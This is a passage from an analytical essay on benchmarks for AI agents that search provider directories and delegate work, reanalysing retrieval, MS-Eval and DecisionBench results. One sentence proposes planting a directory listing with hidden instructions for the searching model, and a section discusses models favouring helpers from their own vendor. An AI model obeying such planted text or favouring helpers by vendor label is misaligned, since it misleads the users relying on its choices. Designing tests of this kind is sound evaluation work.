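| Retrieval, published as NDCG@10 | 31.7 | 20.1 |
| Retrieval, completeness@20 | 57.5% | 3.4% |
| Random order of a strong shortlist, NDCG@5 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
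| Best reranker on the same shortlist, NDCG@5 | 64.6 | 64.7 |

The retrieval results labelled as rank 5 are probably for rank 1. In all 26 rows, NDCG@5 is identical to precision@5. The two measures must agree at rank 1, where both record whether the first result was suitable, but they would be very unlikely to agree in every row at rank 5. The recall figures also suggest a labelling error. For the best method on concrete queries, precision and recall together imply 13 or 14 suitable agents per query if the columns show ranks 1, 5 and 20. If the columns show ranks 5, 10 and 20, as labelled, the implied number falls from 66 to 27 to 14, although it should be the same at every rank.

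On this reading, the best method's first result was suitable for 37.5% of concrete queries and 23.1% of broad descriptions, and the actual NDCG@5 scores are 31.7 and 20.1. Either way, searching from a broad description is much harder than searching from a concrete query.

The completeness figure of 3.4% looks worse than it is, because each description stands for about ten queries and missing one makes the whole task incomplete. A method with an independent 71% chance of covering each of ten queries would cover all ten only about 3% of the time. Still, a user who asks for news monitoring wants all of it to work, and no method came close to that with 20 results.

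#### Good shortlists, poor order

Retrieval results in an appendix are more encouraging for simple jobs. When searching the agents' full documentation, one method placed a suitable agent in its top 20 for 87.8% of single-agent queries, but in first place for only 37.1%. The top-20 figure is more relevant for an agent that plans to look closely at several candidates. For queries with several subtasks, another method's top 20 included at least one useful agent 91.4% of the time and a full team 27.0% of the time.

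Rerankers improved the order slightly. Wu and colleagues gave each reranker the 20 agents that had performed best on the task, so even a random order scored about 50. These scores therefore can't be compared with the retrieval scores. The best reranker covered 28% of the distance from random to perfect order on concrete queries and 32% on descriptions. One of the 11 rerankers did worse than random on concrete queries.

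Reranking barely changed completeness. Random order put a full set of suitable agents in the top five for 61.0% of concrete queries. The best reranker reached 62.5%, and the other ten were all below random. Many of the differences are small and could be noise. They could also arise if rerankers put the agents whose descriptions best match the request at the top, which may fill all five places with translators and leave no room for a price collector.

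Agent descriptions can mislead even when nobody lies. *SW-A²-Bench* (2026) describes agents that other agents had built from software repositories, along with their agent cards. An agent based on the speechbrain package had such a broad description that it was used for a job that suited a more specialised agent based on spleeter. Two chemistry agents both had the profile "Generic software agent", so even a better search method couldn't tell them apart by their cards.

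#### How far to trust the scores

The researchers ran only 20 of the 7,867 executable agents on each query. An agent they didn't run apparently counts as unsuitable, so a method loses points for finding a good agent outside the 20. Three methods chose the 20: BM25, which matches keywords; BGE, which matches meaning; and ToolRet, which is designed for finding tools. ToolRet then came first on concrete queries and BGE on descriptions. They may be the best methods, but they also had an advantage, because the agents they favour were more likely to be among the 20.

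Writing the queries from the agents' own documentation probably makes the search too easy. A query may repeat the wording of a listing, and at least one agent can always do the job, because the researchers discarded queries on which every agent failed. They also tried 200 questions from two benchmarks, one of expert exam questions and one of financial research. The best NDCG@5 scores on these were 19.4 and 16.6, well below the 31.7 on their own queries. They point out that the directory may not contain a good agent for such questions.

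Echoing also complicates their finding that retrieval improves when the index includes usage examples as well as descriptions. NDCG@20 rose for 11 of 12 methods on concrete queries but for only 5 of 12 on broad descriptions. The examples may help because they show what an agent can actually do, as the researchers suggest, but also because the concrete queries came from the same documents.

*Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (Kolluru and Sportsman, 2026) avoided this by using 117 realistic queries that don't repeat the wording of the listings. The search put the right skill file in the top five for only 73.5% of the queries (±8 points), even though the library held just 690 files.

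### Trial jobs before hiring

If descriptions are a poor guide, an agent can give a few candidates a small job and see how they do. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the economic argument for this. A careless provider can publish the same card as a careful one, so reliability earns no premium. A task whose answer the buyer already knows, like the trial page in the heat-pump job, helps to separate the two because it is harder for a bad provider to pass. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

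Wu and colleagues ran an experiment on 100 of their broad descriptions. A language model wrote trial queries, the candidates answered them, and a model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The rerankers then used these scores along with the descriptions.

| Reranker | NDCG@5 without trials | NDCG@5 with trials | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.4% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.5% |
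| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.7% |

These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that such signals "can substantially improve ranking quality". The largest gain is less than one point, the best reranker got worse, and there are no error margins to show whether any of the changes exceed chance. All four rerankers improved at a longer cut-off, but by less than 0.7%.

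The experiment may understate how much trials can help a buyer. If it used the same strong shortlist of candidates as the main reranking test, most of the bad agents that a trial would catch were already gone. The trial queries also had no known answers, so a fluent wrong answer could have scored well. Trials helped more when the candidates' answers differed in quality, so a trial task that every candidate can handle is too easy to be worth paying for.

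One trial is also weak evidence. Suppose half the translators in a directory are good and get 90% of pages right, while the others get 50% right. A translator that passes one page has a 64% chance of being good. If errors on different pages are independent, passing three pages raises this to 85%, but 27% of the good translators will fail at least one of the three. Testing more pages would help, but at some point the trials cost more than the mistakes they prevent. A pass also goes out of date if the provider later changes its model, as Mittal notes.

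An agent might save effort by judging providers on their past work instead of running new trials. Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested this approach at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Their *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes 1,131 simulated experts, which all used the same language model but each searched a different collection of documents. Entrants got the experts' answers to about 15,000 earlier questions, but no descriptions of the experts, and had to predict which experts would do best on new questions.

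The best of 19 entries scored an NDCG@10 of 0.174, or about 17 on the scale that Wu and colleagues use. The organisers still call the signals in past answers highly predictive, which seems much too generous. The result is also very uncertain, because only 37 of the 50 planned test questions had reference answers, and only 16 of those got a relevant answer from any expert. A model did all the judging because the planned human assessment fell through. One team found that an expert's general record predicted success better than its match to the particular question. If that held for real providers, an agent with little information might do well to start with providers that are reliable overall. But the experts differed only in their documents, so they are a poor stand-in for real businesses, which differ in almost every respect.

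### Agents that search, read and try again

The manufacturer's agent searched, looked at the results, and decided whether to search again, and none of these tests measures that. A search method gets one request and returns one list, but an agent can notice that "financial translation" brings up currency converters and try "Japanese annual securities reports" instead. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from agents looking for tools and skill files, which have no prices and can't turn down a job.

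Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 34,198 skill files. A single search by meaning, using the task description, found 38.1% of the right files in its top three results. When the model could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again with the same kind of tool, this rose to 56.8%. With only a keyword search tool, it fell to 24.1%. Searching repeatedly therefore doesn't make up for a bad search tool, and testers comparing agents on search have to give them all the same tool.

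The original request is often a poor search query because it describes the goal rather than the help needed. Ye and colleagues searched for skill files using the text of each task. On two of five sets of tasks, one in logic and one in mathematics, the right file was in the top five results about 32% of the time. The library in that comparison had only 16 files, so five picked at random would have included the right one about as often. Overall accuracy rose when the agent could write queries partway through a task and search a library of 26,262 files. However, agents sometimes failed to search when they should have, and searching took extra time.

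Splitting the task into subtasks before searching also helps. *SING* (2026) compares ways to find MCP servers. On one benchmark, a single search found 31% of the right servers in its top five results, and searching separately for each subtask found 43%. The paper's own method, which also uses a graph of users' likely intentions, found 54%. When the pool contained only relevant servers, the subtask method found 86%. Removing irrelevant servers made more difference than changing the method, which is a reason to be wary of results from small, tidy directories.

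An agent that finds the right help may not use it. Liu and colleagues ran 84 tasks three times each under increasingly realistic conditions. Claude passed 35.4% with no skill files and 55.4% when it was made to load files that people had written for those tasks. It passed 51.2% when it could choose whether to load them, 43.5% when irrelevant files were mixed in, and 40.1% when it had to find the files itself in the full library. If 55.4% is the ceiling, Claude achieved about 24% of the possible improvement when it had to search the library, compared with 79% when it only had to decide whether to load the right files.

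An agent can also do worse with unsuitable help than with none. After the researchers removed the purpose-written files from the library, Kimi K2.5 passed 19.8% of tasks, compared with 21.8% with no files, and Qwen3.5 passed 19.7%, compared with 20.5%. These gaps are small, but they suggest that a search test should include jobs for which the directory has nothing suitable, to see whether the agent gives up in time.

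### Building the missing test

A test of interactive search over providers could start with a directory of about 1,000 listings, most of them copied from real ones. Behind each listing that claims the relevant skill, the tester puts a provider that the tester controls, and measures its success rate in advance on separate jobs. The tester can then plant listings that expose particular mistakes:

| Planted listing | Mistake it exposes |
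|---|---|
| An excellent translator with a two-line description | Passing over a plain card |
| A poor translator with a detailed, confident description | Believing the advertisement |
| A near-copy of the best listing that can't handle tables | Skimming the requirements |
| A general "document assistant" that matches most queries | Settling for a broad match when a specialist exists |
| A translator that is careful on trial pages and careless afterwards | Relying on a short trial |

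The near-copies have some precedent. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial cards, 150 of which share another card's domain and specialty but differ in a detail that the query mentions. Another listing could hide instructions in its description, which the searching model will read. The tester should write the jobs without looking at the listings, shuffle the listings' names and positions between runs, and leave some jobs with no suitable provider.

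The agent gets a fixed budget and pays for each action, for example 5 cents for a search, 1 cent to open a card and 50 cents for a trial page. *RecoAtlas* (2026), which tests shopping agents, similarly limits each agent to six rounds of tool use. But if an agent submits too few products, the software around it can fill the remaining places with products the agent has already seen. A hiring test shouldn't do this, because adding four random translators to one good one doesn't show that the agent can find five good ones.

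The main score is the measured success rate of the best provider on the agent's final shortlist. Recording the best provider in any of its search results, and the best whose card it opened, helps explain a low score. If a translator with a 95% success rate appeared in the results but the agent never opened its card, the agent's queries worked and it failed at choosing which cards to read. The tester should also run a single search with the job description as the query, as a baseline for measuring how much the agent's extra searches help.

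The score should also include cost, but quality per dollar is misleading when used alone. Suppose one agent spends 50 cents and finds a translator that gets 70% of filings right, while another spends $2 and finds one that gets 90% right. The first agent gets 140 percentage points per dollar and the second gets 45. But if each bad filing costs $3 to replace, the expected replacement cost over 12 filings is $10.80 with the first translator and $3.60 with the second. Including the search, the totals are $11.30 and $5.60, so the second agent saves the manufacturer about half the money despite its much lower ratio. For a single filing, the first agent's choice would be cheaper, at $1.40 compared with $2.30. The tester should therefore run the test at several budgets and publish the best success rate found at each, so that a buyer can apply the figures to a job of any size.

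## Testing the choice of when to delegate and to whom

The manufacturer's agent has found its translators and now has to decide which work to hand over, and to whom. It can misjudge when to delegate, either by paying for work it could do itself or by keeping work it does badly. It can also delegate the right work to the wrong helper. Either error can lead to the same bad report, so a tester has to measure them separately.

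Suppose a correct translation is worth $10 to the manufacturer and a wrong one is worth nothing. The expected value of each option is $10 times the chance of a correct translation, minus the cost.

| Option | Cost | Filing: chance correct | Filing: expected value | Press release: chance correct | Press release: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does it alone | $1 | 50% | $4.00 | 95% | $8.50 |
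| Translator A | $2 | 90% | $7.00 | 95% | $7.50 |
| Translator B | $3 | 60% | $3.00 | 60% | $3.00 |

Translator A is the best option for the filing. An agent that translates the filing itself loses $3 compared with hiring A, all of it from not delegating. An agent that hires B loses $4, all of it from choosing B over A, since delegating was right. The agent should translate the press release itself. If it hires B instead, it loses $5.50, of which $1 comes from delegating and $4.50 from choosing B over A.

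The right time to delegate therefore depends on who is available. If B were the only translator, the agent should keep both documents.

The most detailed published evidence comes from two benchmarks. MS-Eval mainly tests when an agent delegates, and DecisionBench mainly tests which helper it chooses. Both use subagents that the testers supplied.

### When to delegate

Ding and colleagues published MS-Eval in October 2026. It has 166 office tasks, such as turning five research papers into a spreadsheet and a set of slides. The researchers judged that an agent could do 77 of these efficiently on its own. For the other 89, they wrote plans setting out when to start subagents, which kinds to use, and what each should do. In the 22 tasks where subagents only gather information, the plans use an average of 8.6 subagents.

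Two rates compare an agent's decisions with these labels:

under-delegation rate = tasks that needed help but got none / all tasks that needed help

over-delegation rate = tasks that needed no help but got some / all tasks that needed no help

Neither rate means much without the other, because an agent that always delegates scores 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second, and one that never delegates scores the reverse. Subtracting both rates from 100 gives a rough measure of how well an agent tells the two kinds of task apart. This measure is zero for an agent that always delegates, never delegates, or decides by tossing a coin.

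| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Separation (points) | MSQ index | Change in success rate from solo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 32.7 | 17.9% | +10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 30.9 | 13.2% | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 26.2 | 24.6% | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 26.1 | 20.8% | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 24.6 | 22.7% | +10.2 |
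| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 22.5 | 16.9% | +1.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 11.3 | 6.3% | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −1.3 | 15.6% | −21.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 72 of the 77 tasks that needed no help and in 82 of the 89 that did. These shares are almost the same, so it seems to have delegated more or less regardless of whether a task needed help. With subagents, it did much worse than when working alone, largely because they passed on errors, and it cost about $4.20 more per task.

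Kimi-K3 erred in the other direction. It failed to delegate in 50.5% of the tasks that needed help, but delegated in only 16.8% of those that didn't. Its separation is the largest in the table, but the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so it may be no better at deciding when to delegate than most of the others. The gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for chance to explain.

Kimi-K3 was also the only model that improved on its solo runs in success, number of steps and cost. Delegation may not explain all of the improvement. Of the 26 tasks that it failed alone but solved in the run with subagents available, it solved 13 without starting any subagents. Its instructions also differed between the two runs. The comparison uses only one pair of runs for each task and model, so luck probably played a part. MS-Eval runs on a harness from Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi-K3, and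 this may give the model an advantage.

The smaller changes in the last column could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 gained 16 tasks and lost 9, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 15 and lost 22. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9 and lost 45, a change that is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Comparing the agent's plan with the researchers' plan

An agent can delegate at the right time and still hand over the wrong parts of the task. Ding and colleagues check for this with hit scores. A language model labels the job each subagent did, such as searching scholarly papers or writing a spreadsheet, and software matches these jobs one to one with the jobs in the researchers' plan. Hit precision is the share of delegated jobs that match the plan, and hit recall is the share of planned jobs that the agent delegated.

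For example, suppose the plan for the heat-pump report has subagents translating filings, collecting prices and drawing charts. The agent delegates translation, charts, proofreading and formatting. Two of the four jobs it delegates are in the plan, so precision is 50%. It delegates two of the three planned jobs, so recall is 67%. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 57%.

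The MSQ index multiplies the F1 score by the average of three comparisons with the solo run:

MSQ = F1 × (*U*success + *U*steps + *U*cost) / 3

Each *U* is 50% if delegation made no difference, and higher if it helped. For success, *U* is the delegated score divided by the sum of the delegated and solo scores. For steps and cost, where lower is better, the numerator is the solo figure instead. The success comparison covers only the tasks in which the agent delegated, and the steps and cost comparisons cover only those that it also solved.

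GLM-5.3 has the highest index of the eight models. Its precision of 46.4% and recall of 56.9% give an F1 score of 51.1%, and its three comparisons (50.8%, 52.7% and 40.5%) average 48.0%. Multiplying the F1 score by that average gives 24.5%, and the published 24.6% presumably comes from unrounded figures. On these tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded about 3% more often than it did alone, took about 10% fewer steps and cost 47% more.

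That result is modest for first place, and the ranking depends heavily on agreement with the plan. Kimi-K3 had the highest average of any model on the three comparisons, 52.6%, but came fourth because its F1 score was only 34.1%. An agent that never delegates scores zero, even if working alone was the best decision every time. A buyer would learn more from the success rate and cost than from the index.

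Models are also hard to compare on the index, because it includes only the tasks in which each model chose to delegate. MiniMax-M3 delegated in 25 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 154, so their comparisons with solo runs cover very different sets of tasks.

### Why following the plan didn't raise the success rate

To set an upper bound for MS-Eval, Ding and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash follow their plans. It followed them closely, under-delegating in 2.2% of tasks and over-delegating in 1.3%, with an F1 score of 92.5%. Yet its success rate on the tasks it delegated was about 2% lower than when it worked alone, which is effectively no change. It needed 13% fewer steps but cost 3.2 times as much.

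The plans' emphasis on parallel work probably explains much of this, since parallel work mostly saves time. MS-Eval counts only the slowest of the parallel subagents' steps, so splitting a search among five subagents reduces the step count even if it doesn't improve the answer. The subagents also appear to have used the same model as the main agent. If so, they could help with a task that was too long for one agent, but not with one that required knowledge the model lacked. In the heat-pump job, running twelve copies of the manufacturer's agent would translate the filings sooner, but the translations would still be poor.

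MS-Eval includes some tasks that an agent finished only with parallel work. Kimi-K3, for example, hit the 100-step limit on one task when working alone but finished it in 67 steps with subagents. But for many tasks, the label "needs delegation" seems to mean "would be quicker with delegation". A user who is happy to wait an hour might prefer an agent that under-delegates by this standard, particularly at a third of the price.

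The plans were also tested on only one model, with general-purpose subagents, so a stronger model might benefit more from them. For now, the over- and under-delegation rates measure agreement with one reasonable theory of when to delegate rather than directly measuring how often the agent made the wrong decision.

The wording of tasks may also affect the rates. The task about research papers includes the note "this is a multi-agent task" and asks for a single subagent to write each file, so an agent that delegates is following instructions. If any of the 77 tasks labelled as needing no help contain a similar note, obeying it counts as over-delegation.

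### The same model with different instructions

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran MS-Eval with three general subagents: a planner, an explorer and a coder. It under-delegated in 52.8% of tasks and over-delegated in 9.0%. When the researchers replaced the explorer and coder with six specialists, under-delegation fell to 16.8% and over-delegation rose to 57.1%.

Ding and colleagues conclude that specialised subagents are the best practical option, because they raised the F1 score and the index. But separation fell from 38 points to 26. That drop could be chance, but it is no evidence that the model got better at deciding when to delegate. The model may just have become more likely to delegate. The prompt's worked examples could have encouraged this, since one shows the agent starting a subagent to make a calendar entry and send an email, which the agent could easily do itself.

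A test of when an agent delegates should therefore use several sets of instructions. If over-delegation ranges from 9% to 57% depending on how the instructions describe the subagents, a result from one set reflects the instructions as much as the model.

### Better labels for timing

A tester can find out whether a task needs help by running it with and without subagents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the files and task the same and changed only an instruction that either required or prohibited subagents. Each of the five scenarios had 20 runs per condition. With subagents, the agents opened 97.3% of the files and read 87.3% of the material, compared with 86.9% and 67.0% without them. These figures measure how thoroughly the agents read, not whether their conclusions were right, but the same design would work for measuring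 success rates.

Measuring whether delegation helps on a single task would take many runs. If an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with subagents, a tester needs about 150 runs under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Labelling every task this way is impractical for most benchmarks, but a tester could group similar tasks and estimate the benefit of delegating for each group.

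The label should also account for price, since the same improvement can be worth buying for one user and not for another. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) builds prices into its tasks. A local keyword search costs 18 units, a broader web search 70, a research agent 260 and a human on call 520. Calling the research agent for something a keyword search could find therefore has a measurable cost. Some tasks require a more expensive model, so an agent can't do well just by being frugal. The designers still decide the sensible course of action, but readers can see how much each departure from it costs.

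### Why agents get the timing wrong

Overconfidence is one likely reason an agent keeps work it should delegate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. They report that every model was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on, which is when an agent in trouble most needs to ask for help.

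This could explain Kimi-K3's missed opportunities, but not GPT-5.6 Sol's constant delegation. An agent that delegates everything may overestimate its subagents, ignore their cost, or use every tool it has out of habit. A tester could distinguish these by asking the agent, before it decides, how likely it is to succeed alone and with help. The agent is poorly calibrated if its estimates are wrong but its decision follows from them, whereas if the estimates are good and it delegates anyway, the problem is in how it decides.

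Training a model to solve tasks better doesn't seem to be enough to teach it when to delegate. *EdgeWise* (2026) describes a small model that could call a larger one in the cloud. The researchers trained one version to solve tasks better and then taught it how to delegate, but it did worse than a version whose training rewarded good decisions about when to delegate. The second version solved 71.9% of tasks. This supports treating knowing when to delegate as a separate skill, at least for small models.

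*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the timing of delegation as a choice, made before answering, between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Training a model to make this choice can also change how well it solves problems, and therefore which ones it should pass on. A tester who measures solo ability once and reuses the figures for later versions of the model may therefore mislabel which decisions are correct.

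*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that coding agents generally started more subagents on harder tasks. A sensible agent would do this, but the pattern alone doesn't show good judgement, because harder tasks also tend to be longer and offer more occasions to delegate.

### Whom to pick

DecisionBench, which Gao and colleagues published in May 2026, tests the choice of whom to delegate to. Each of 11 models takes a turn as the delegating agent and can call the other 10. The tasks are 133 general research questions, 132 customer-service conversations and 160 exercises in calling software functions. Every model did every task under each of five conditions, for 23,375 runs in total.

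The conditions differ in what the agent can learn about its helpers. In one, it sees only their names. In another, it can request a profile of any helper, with success rates and costs measured on a separate set of tasks. The other three put a description of the helpers in the agent's instructions from the start and let it request the full profiles. Depending on the condition, the description contains the same measured statistics, summaries written by two other language models, or a person's compilation of vendors' claims and public rankings.

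Routing fidelity is the share of delegations that go to the best helper for the skill involved. Fixed rules label the agent's work before each delegation with one of seven skills, such as finding information or doing calculations. The best helper is the one with the highest success rate on that skill in the earlier tasks. An agent that picked one of the ten helpers at random would score about 10%.

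| Information about helpers | Delegations scored | Best helper chosen | Routing fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 48 | 14.2% |
| Measured profiles on request | 122 | 36 | 29.5% |
| Measured statistics in the instructions | 250 | 52 | 20.8% |
| Model-written summaries in the instructions | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Vendors' claims and public rankings in the instructions | 227 | 17 | 7.5% |

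Gao and colleagues conclude that the way an agent gets the information matters more than its content, and recommend letting agents request profiles instead of putting descriptions in their instructions. To test this, we need to compare conditions with the same content. Only the second and third rows qualify, with 29.5% and 20.8%. The usual statistic for comparing two shares is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

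where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of delegations. Here *z* is about 1.8, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96 for ruling out chance. Profiles on request may well be better, but the evidence for that ranking is thin.

The improvement over names alone, from 14.2% to 29.5%, has stronger statistical support, with *z* at about 3.4. Even that value is probably too high, because the formula assumes independent delegations, and a few models made a large share of them. Also, only the agents that could request profiles were told to delegate when a helper had a materially higher success rate, so some of the gain may be due to that extra guidance.

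The last row may be the most relevant to agents that hire strangers, because descriptions based on vendors' claims and public rankings resemble agent cards more than measured statistics do. Agents given these descriptions chose the best helper less often than agents given only names (*z* is about 2.6). One person compiled the descriptions, so another compilation might do better, but the result suggests that more information about a provider can lead to a worse choice.

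#### What routing fidelity leaves out

The benchmark ranks helpers by the same statistics that appear in the measured profiles, so an agent with access to these profiles could look up the top helper. It still picked that helper in less than 30% of delegations. This is a low score, even though the agent had to identify the relevant skill and compare ten profiles.

The ranking is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41 of the 52 earlier tasks that involved calling tools correctly (79%) and came fifth of 11 on that skill. Its score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance may explain much of the order near the top. An agent gets no credit for picking the second-best helper, even if that helper is practically tied with the best. It also gets no credit for choosing a helper that is nearly as good and much cheaper, as the manufacturer's agent did with its translators.

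This one skill accounts for most of the scored delegations, including 688 of the 832 in the four conditions with descriptions or profiles. The rules apply this label to any tool call that isn't a search or a calculation, so it covers a wide range of work. An agent could score well by finding the best helper for that label and always calling it, so the test shows little about whether an agent can match different jobs to different specialists.

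A better score would be the average difference in value between the best available helper and the chosen one. This penalizes a near miss only slightly and takes price into account. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) does something similar for coding tasks. It ran every model on every task and recorded the score and cost, then used these to calculate how far each choice fell short of the best model for that task. Running everything is expensive, which limits the size of such a test, but the answers no longer depend on a handful of broad skill labels.

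### Better choices, same results

Choosing better helpers had no visible effect on the finished work. Agents averaged 40.7% on the research questions when they saw only names and 40.8% when they could request profiles. The averages were 69.5% and 69.4% for customer service, and 53.6% and 53.9% for function calling. None of the four kinds of information made a statistically detectable difference overall.

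The choice of helper may still matter, but agents that could request profiles delegated only about 8 times per 100 tasks. Suppose 15 more of every 100 delegations went to the best helper, and each of these raised the chance of completing the task by a generous 30 percentage points. The overall success rate would rise by 0.08 × 0.15 × 30, or about 0.4 points, which the experiment couldn't have detected with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

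Agents with profiles also delegated less often, so they didn't make more good choices in total. The table shows 36 delegations to the best helper with profiles on request and 48 with names only. These counts cover only about a third of all delegations, judging by the published delegation rates, but they suggest that profiles mainly discouraged bad delegations. That would save money without necessarily raising the success rate, and average cost did fall on all three sets of tasks.

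Individual models varied more. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.6% to 57.1% on the research questions when it could request profiles, and its routing fidelity rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below its 31.6% baseline with every kind of information. Gemini's gain is the largest of 132 comparisons, each based on a single run, so a repeat would probably show a smaller gain.

To measure the value of choosing outside agents well, a tester should include a version of the test in which the agent has to delegate every task. The agent no longer decides when to delegate, and each choice of whom to delegate to directly affects the score. The tester can then restore the option of working alone and see how much of the benefit of choosing well remains.

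### Preference for models from the same vendor

An agent might choose a helper because the same company made both. Gao and colleagues compare the share of an agent's delegations that go to its own vendor's models with the share expected from random choice. If the pool, including the agent, has *N* models and the vendor made *k* of them, the expected share is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). For GPT-5.5, this is 10%, since OpenAI also made one of the ten helpers, GPT-5.4.

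GPT-5.5 sent about 19 of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, 3.65 times the share expected by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a ratio of 1.85, but that is 5 delegations out of 27 when chance would give about 3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash had ratios of about 1.5, based on 594 delegations each. Claude models showed no preference for their own vendor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own less often than expected.

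GPT-5.5 chose GPT-5.4 too often for chance to explain, but that isn't necessarily bias. Random choice is a poor baseline because the helpers differ in quality and price. If agents from other vendors also chose GPT-5.4 often, GPT-5.5's preference would be unsurprising. A fairer comparison would take the rate at which GPT-5.5 chose GPT-5.4 and subtract the rate at which the other agents chose it for similar work.

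*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) makes this kind of correction for a related question, whether models prefer their own writing. It reanalyses an experiment in which models chose between texts such as product descriptions. Each of the five models picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. After allowing for this shared taste, the paper found no detectable preference for a model's own text. The author discloses a business interest in the question, but the analysis shows that a model can easily seem to favour its own text when other models like that text too.

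Labels can affect a model's choices even when writing style doesn't. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models they were either ChatGPT or Gemini and asked them to rate job candidates and software associated with one or the other. In 20 of 24 tests, the models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. An agent that can see which vendor a helper comes from might do the same, and misleading identity labels could then influence its choice.

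DecisionBench could distinguish between these explanations by repeating some runs with the vendor names removed and others with them swapped. If GPT-5.5 still sent its work to GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4's profile had another company's name on it, it would probably be responding to the profile's contents. If its choices changed with the name, the preference would be a bias worth correcting.

### How much better the choices could be

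DecisionBench's ceiling, the score with perfect choices, is 67.5% on the research questions, 84.8% on customer service and 84.9% on calling functions. Perfect choices would improve on the scores with names only by 27, 15 and 31 points.

Some of that gap may be luck, and the rest depends on optimistic assumptions. The ceiling assumes that the agent knows before it starts which skill will matter most, although the benchmark identifies that skill afterwards from a record of the attempt. It also assumes that a helper does as well on a forwarded task as it did on its own earlier tasks, with nothing lost in the handover. It leaves out the cost of planning and of using the helper's answer.

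Gao and colleagues tested the assumption about handovers. If helpers achieve only 70% of their earlier success rates, the gaps shrink to 15, 6 and 19 points. That leaves some room for improvement, particularly in research and function calls, but much less than in the headline figures.

Much of the gap comes from weak agents. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on the research questions and had a ceiling of 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% and had almost no room to improve. Most of MiniMax's possible gain would come from letting a stronger model do the work, and a user could get that gain by starting with the stronger model. If Gemini performed as well when called as a helper, an agent could beat the 80% ceiling by sending it every research question.

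Even a carefully measured ceiling can be out of reach. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives a proof that relates it to what the chooser knows. Let *R*ₘ be 1 if helper *m* completes a task and 0 if it fails, and let *Z* be the information available when choosing. Then

max E[*R*ₘ] ≤ E[max E(*R*ₘ | *Z*)] ≤ E[max *R*ₘ]

where E is the average over tasks and max picks the best helper. The left side is the success rate from always using the best single helper. The middle is the best that anyone can do with the information in *Z*, and the right side is the score of someone who already knows which helpers will succeed.

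Suppose one translator gets 90% of annual reports and 30% of press releases right, another has the reverse record, and the work is split evenly between the two kinds. Always using the same translator gets 60% of the documents right, while choosing by document type gets 90%. If the translators' errors are independent, at least one of them succeeds 93% of the time, but an agent can't reach 93% by looking only at the document type. Scoring an agent that achieves 90% this way against 93% would therefore count mistakes in delegation that it didn't make.

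Adding helpers can widen this gap, because a bigger pool raises the apparent upper limit on performance without necessarily making good results more achievable. *OrchSLM* (2026) examines ways of choosing among answers from up to seven small models. The chance that at least one model was right kept rising as the pool grew, but the accuracy of the chosen answer typically peaked with three or four models. The extra models added some correct answers, but also consistent wrong ones that made the correct answers harder to recognise.

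### What changes when the helpers are paid strangers

Agents in DecisionBench may have done slightly better than chance with names alone by relying on the models' reputations, which wouldn't help with unfamiliar agents. A tester can check this by replacing the models' names with invented ones and giving each model an agent card. If routing fidelity falls to chance, the agent was relying on reputation.

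Unfamiliar agents also come without measured profiles, so hiring one that performs badly isn't always a mistake. The tester should compare the agent's decision with the best one possible on the evidence it had or could have obtained, and then with the best one possible given the true success rates. The first comparison measures judgement, and the second shows how much the lack of information hurt the decision.

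The cost of finding and hiring a paid provider also affects when to delegate. In the example at the start of this section, hiring translator A was worth $3 more per filing than doing the work alone. If the search, trial pages and negotiation cost $6, hiring A for one filing loses $3, while hiring it for all twelve gains $30.

The prices in *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for agents, produce a similar result by design. An agent spends tokens on every strategic decision, whatever the contract is worth, and a contract for a single task can't cover the cost of the reasoning needed to trade it. A test of when to delegate to paid providers should therefore vary the size of the job. An agent that delegates one filing as readily as twelve isn't taking these costs into account.

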